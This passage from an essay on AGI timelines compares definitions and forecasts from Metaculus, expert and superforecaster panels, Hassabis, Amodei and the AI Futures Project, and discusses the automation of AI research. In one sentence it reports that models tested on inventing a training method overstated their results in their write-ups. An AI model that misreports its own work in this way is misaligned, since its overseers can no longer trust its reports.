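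These errors are a good reason to expect AI to improve faster than the surveys imply. They are weaker evidence of when AI will be able to do everything, because most of the forecasts Todd scored were about benchmarks and company revenue. A forecaster who badly underestimated progress in mathematics could still be right that AI will take decades to be able to do plumbing. Most forecasters also correctly expected no large effect on employment or economic growth by now.

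### Prediction questions with written rules

The forecasting site Metaculus tries to avoid arguments about what "AGI" means by listing conditions in advance. The easier of its two well-known AGI questions, *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (Anthony, 2020), requires a system to pass a fairly easy Turing test, answer questions about ambiguous pronouns, do well on the mathematics part of an American college entrance exam, and learn to explore every room of the old video game Montezuma's Revenge. The harder question replaces these with difficult exams in many subjects, programming problems, the assembly of a detailed model car, and a two-hour Turing test in which the judges actively try to identify the machine.

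Both questions rule out a collection of tools. *When will the first general AI system be devised*, a copy of the harder question on another site, requires "a single unified software system", so a language model, a chess engine and a robot from three different companies would not count even if together they met all the conditions.

In February 2025 Metaculus gave a median of 2026 for the easier question. By October the estimate had moved more than a year later, to 17 October 2027, even though AI had kept improving. The question's list of conditions helps to explain this. GPT-4 had already reached the required mathematics score in 2023, but getting better at mathematics does not help a system finish Montezuma's Revenge, which is another condition. One trader in *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?*, a betting market on the same question, bet against it because of that game and the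 rule that the system must be unified.

Longterm Wiki's copy of the page, stored on 15 March 2026, shows an estimate of September 2032 for the harder question. This date depends on robotics as well as intelligence because the question requires a machine to assemble a model car. If a machine could do every desk job in 2029 but couldn't assemble the car, the question would stay open.

### Current dates and what they are dates for

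The most carefully worded recent forecast comes from the standing panel that Murphy and colleagues described. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports when panellists, surveyed in April and May 2026, expected most of the panel to agree that AGI existed. To count as AGI, a system had to be on sale and cost no more than five times as much to run as equivalent human labour. It also had to outperform nine out of ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation on at least 90% of that occupation's useful non-physical work.

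The median expert gave this an 80% chance of happening before 2100 and, if it did, a 50% chance of happening by 2050. The 2050 date is often quoted without that condition. The overall chance reaches 50% when the conditional chance reaches 62.5%, since 0.8 × 0.625 = 0.5. The experts put the conditional chance at 75% by 2065, so their overall chance reaches 50% somewhere around 2057.

The definition allows for some failure within an occupation, but AI must be able to do every occupation. If AI beat nearly every lawyer, accountant and programmer in 2032 but was still a poor judge or diplomat, the panel could not yet count it as AGI. This may explain why the same experts expect AI to manage eight-hour software tasks with 80% reliability by 2030, two decades before AGI. They were also too cautious about the near future. Their median forecast for the longest such task at the end of 2026 was 3 hours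 and 24 minutes, and Anthropic's Mythos model reached 3 hours and 6 minutes before the survey had closed.

Demis Hassabis's definition sounds at least as demanding, but his date is much earlier. *AI luminaries at Davos clash over how close human-level intelligence really is* (Kahn, 2026) reports that in January Hassabis expected AGI in five to ten years. He defined it as a system with all the cognitive abilities that people have, "and I mean all", including the creativity of the greatest scientists and artists. He thought one or two more breakthroughs might be enough, and listed learning from a few examples, continual learning, long-term memory and better planning among the gaps. His early date is easier to understand if he expects a few underlying abilities to make almost all the others possible.

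At the same meeting, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, predicted that AI would do all the work of software developers within a year and Nobel-level research in several fields within two. Both predictions could come true without AI being able to do every desk job.

| Forecaster | What has to arrive | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Expert panel, spring 2026 | A system better than most professionals in every desk occupation | 2050, if before 2100 |
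| Superforecasters, spring 2026 | The same | 2047, if before 2100 |
| Metaculus, March 2026 | One system that meets a list of conditions, including robotic assembly | September 2032 |
| Hassabis, January 2026 | A system with every human cognitive ability | 2031 to 2036 |
| Amodei, January 2026 | Nobel-level research in several fields | By early 2028 |

Definitions can't explain all of the spread in forecasts. According to AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, entrants in a contest to predict AI progress in 2025 gave a median date of 2030 for AI that is better than humans at every cognitive task. The researchers in Grace's survey gave 2047 for a similar definition that also included physical work. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* describes the 421 contestants as mostly junior people who had heard about the contest from a newsletter or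 on X. People who follow AI news that closely probably expect AGI sooner than most. But their forecasts of benchmark scores turned out about right, while established experts' forecasts about mathematics were less accurate.

Forecasts also depend on the method researchers use. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) found that in early 2026, prediction markets and models that extrapolate from growth in computing power mostly gave dates in the 2030s, well before the survey's 2047.

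Some forecasts include no definition of AGI. The investor Nathan Benaich publishes a yearly *State of AI Report*, and the last of his nine predictions in October 2026 was just "AGI 2027". Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, asks how anyone will score it. Benaich had marked his ten predictions from the previous year as two right, five partly right and three wrong, and insisted that a prediction with several conditions had to meet all of them. "AGI 2027" has no conditions. If somebody announces an AGI in 2027, Benaich could count the prediction as right, and a reader with a stricter definition could call it wrong.

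### Forecasts without the word

People who care about the consequences of AI can often ask about them directly. Mowshowitz distinguishes between when a system with a particular ability arrives, when it affects the physical world, and when people can no longer change the outcome. These could be years apart.

One alternative is to forecast economic transformation. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel to rate AI's likely importance in 2040 on a scale devised by the forecaster Nate Silver, which puts credit cards at level 7, electricity at 8, agriculture at 9 and the rise of humans at 10. On average, the experts gave a 35% chance to level 8, 24% to level 9 and 11% to level 10. They therefore see a 70% chance that AI will matter at least as much as electricity by 2040, ten years before their date for AGI. Many specialised tools could have that effect as easily as one general system,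 so forecasters can answer this question without deciding whether AGI is real.

Another threshold is an AI that an employer could use to replace a remote worker, meaning someone who works entirely on a computer. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, gave models real tasks from their own organisation, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and marked the work by the standards they apply to colleagues. The best two models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65% of the marks, which doesn't mean they finished 65% of the jobs. A report with excellent charts and a wrong conclusion might get 65%, and someone would still have to redo it.

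### Automated AI research

A third threshold is the automation of AI research. The AI Futures Project, whose members wrote the *AI 2027* scenario, defines two stages of this. A leading AI company has an "automated coder" when it would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software. It has a "superhuman AI researcher" when it would rather dismiss all its human researchers than have the world's best human researchers and no AI.

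These definitions avoid the problem of the last task, because the company might prefer AI to its staff even if AI were bad at a few parts of the work. A farmer might likewise choose a tractor over twenty labourers, even though the tractor can't mend a fence.

They are still hard to forecast. The group first used the length of software tasks that AI can complete, measured by the research organisation METR. But Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) admit in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that nobody knows what length would make a company choose AI over its engineers, or whether any length would be enough, so the group also began using estimates of how much AI speeds up programmers. At METR, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure as they grow.

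The group's dates have moved a good deal. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median forecast for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. In November, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecast that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slowed down, and gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

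Their main reason was a METR report on Anthropic. METR estimated that the company was making progress about twice as fast as it used to, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues take this to mean that AI alone makes progress 1.7 times as fast. Three months earlier, even their most aggressive model had put the chance of such a large effect by November below 4%. Several simple extrapolations then gave dates between mid-2027 and mid-2028. Some of these rely on what Anthropic's staff say about their own productivity, which Lifland and colleagues accept may be too optimistic.

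A month earlier, Owen and Bye (2026) had published a much less encouraging result in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* They asked models to invent a training method as good as one that human researchers had recently published, in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. The models had never seen the paper describing that method. After experiments that used thousands of dollars' worth of computing, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. The models' write-ups overstated these results.

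Both findings can be true, because AI can speed up a laboratory by writing code and running experiments even if people still have to supply most of the new ideas. The human work then limits how fast the laboratory can go, as with programmers and releases. Owen and Bye's test covers only one invention, though, and newer models have done better. Those models had already been exposed to the method, so their results are harder to interpret. Mowshowitz puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 a little below 50%, which seems reasonable because the higher estimates rely heavily on one report about one company.

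Earlier forecasters thought a large acceleration unlikely. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a pilot study in which experts in forecasting AI gave a 20% chance, and superforecasters an 8% chance, that AI would soon make six years' worth of progress in two. That pace would be three times the normal one, which is the top of METR's range for Anthropic.

If AI does take over research, other abilities should arrive close together even if they have nothing in common. In the earlier example of 100 separate tasks, about 22 are left after 15 years, and they would take another 37 years to finish. If AI begins to do the research at that point and all remaining work goes ten times as fast, they take less than four, so machines can do everything after about 19 years instead of 52. In practice some tasks would speed up much less, because researchers would still need to wait for experiments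 on patients or build and test robots. But someone who thinks AGI is only a name for many tools could accept this argument and expect nearly all the tools to arrive within a few years of one another.

### Whether an ill-defined thing must be far away

Discussing arguments over whether AGI has arrived, the AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving pointed out in 2026 that people agree on where a vague destination is while they are far away, and start to dispute it only when they get there. Walkers ten miles from a forest can all point to it, but at the edge, where the trees thin out into bushes and grass, they may disagree about whether they have entered it.

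Without an agreed definition, AGI has a range of possible arrival dates, which counts against the common inference that it must be far off because nobody can define it. Middle age is ill-defined too. One person may say it starts at 40 and another at 50, but it isn't far off for a man of 39. In 2026, the range for AGI begins several years in the past, with Agüera y Arcas's view that the first language models qualified, and extends past the middle of the century.

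Disagreement about whether AGI is here may be weak evidence that it is near. Hardly anyone argued that Deep Blue was an AGI, because it failed every definition. The announcements of September 2026 caused a dispute because Astra met some definitions and not others. The evidence is weak because companies gain attention and money from declaring success early, so a dispute could start well before any system meets a definition of AGI.

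A better argument for late dates is that we may not know what AI lacks. In Second Thoughts' *35 Thoughts About AGI and 1 About GPT-5*, the author was sure in August 2025 that existing AI was not AGI but couldn't say exactly why. He compared it to the computer-animated films he used to see at a yearly conference. Each year's films looked realistic until he saw better shadows or hair in the next year's and noticed what had been missing. Each new AI model might likewise reveal a weakness that nobody had thought to list. He suspected that people who expect AGI soon overlook the skills needed for projects that last months, partly because nobody understands those skills very well.

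This is a reason to add years to a forecast, but how many depends on how the tasks are related. Suppose the list of 100 tasks missed another 100. If all the tasks are separate and about equally hard, the extra tasks delay the last one by seven years. If they mostly depend on one ability, as in the middle row of the table, the delay is less than a year and a half. A missed task far harder than the rest could cause a much longer delay, and no forecaster can rule that out by studying the tasks already on the list.
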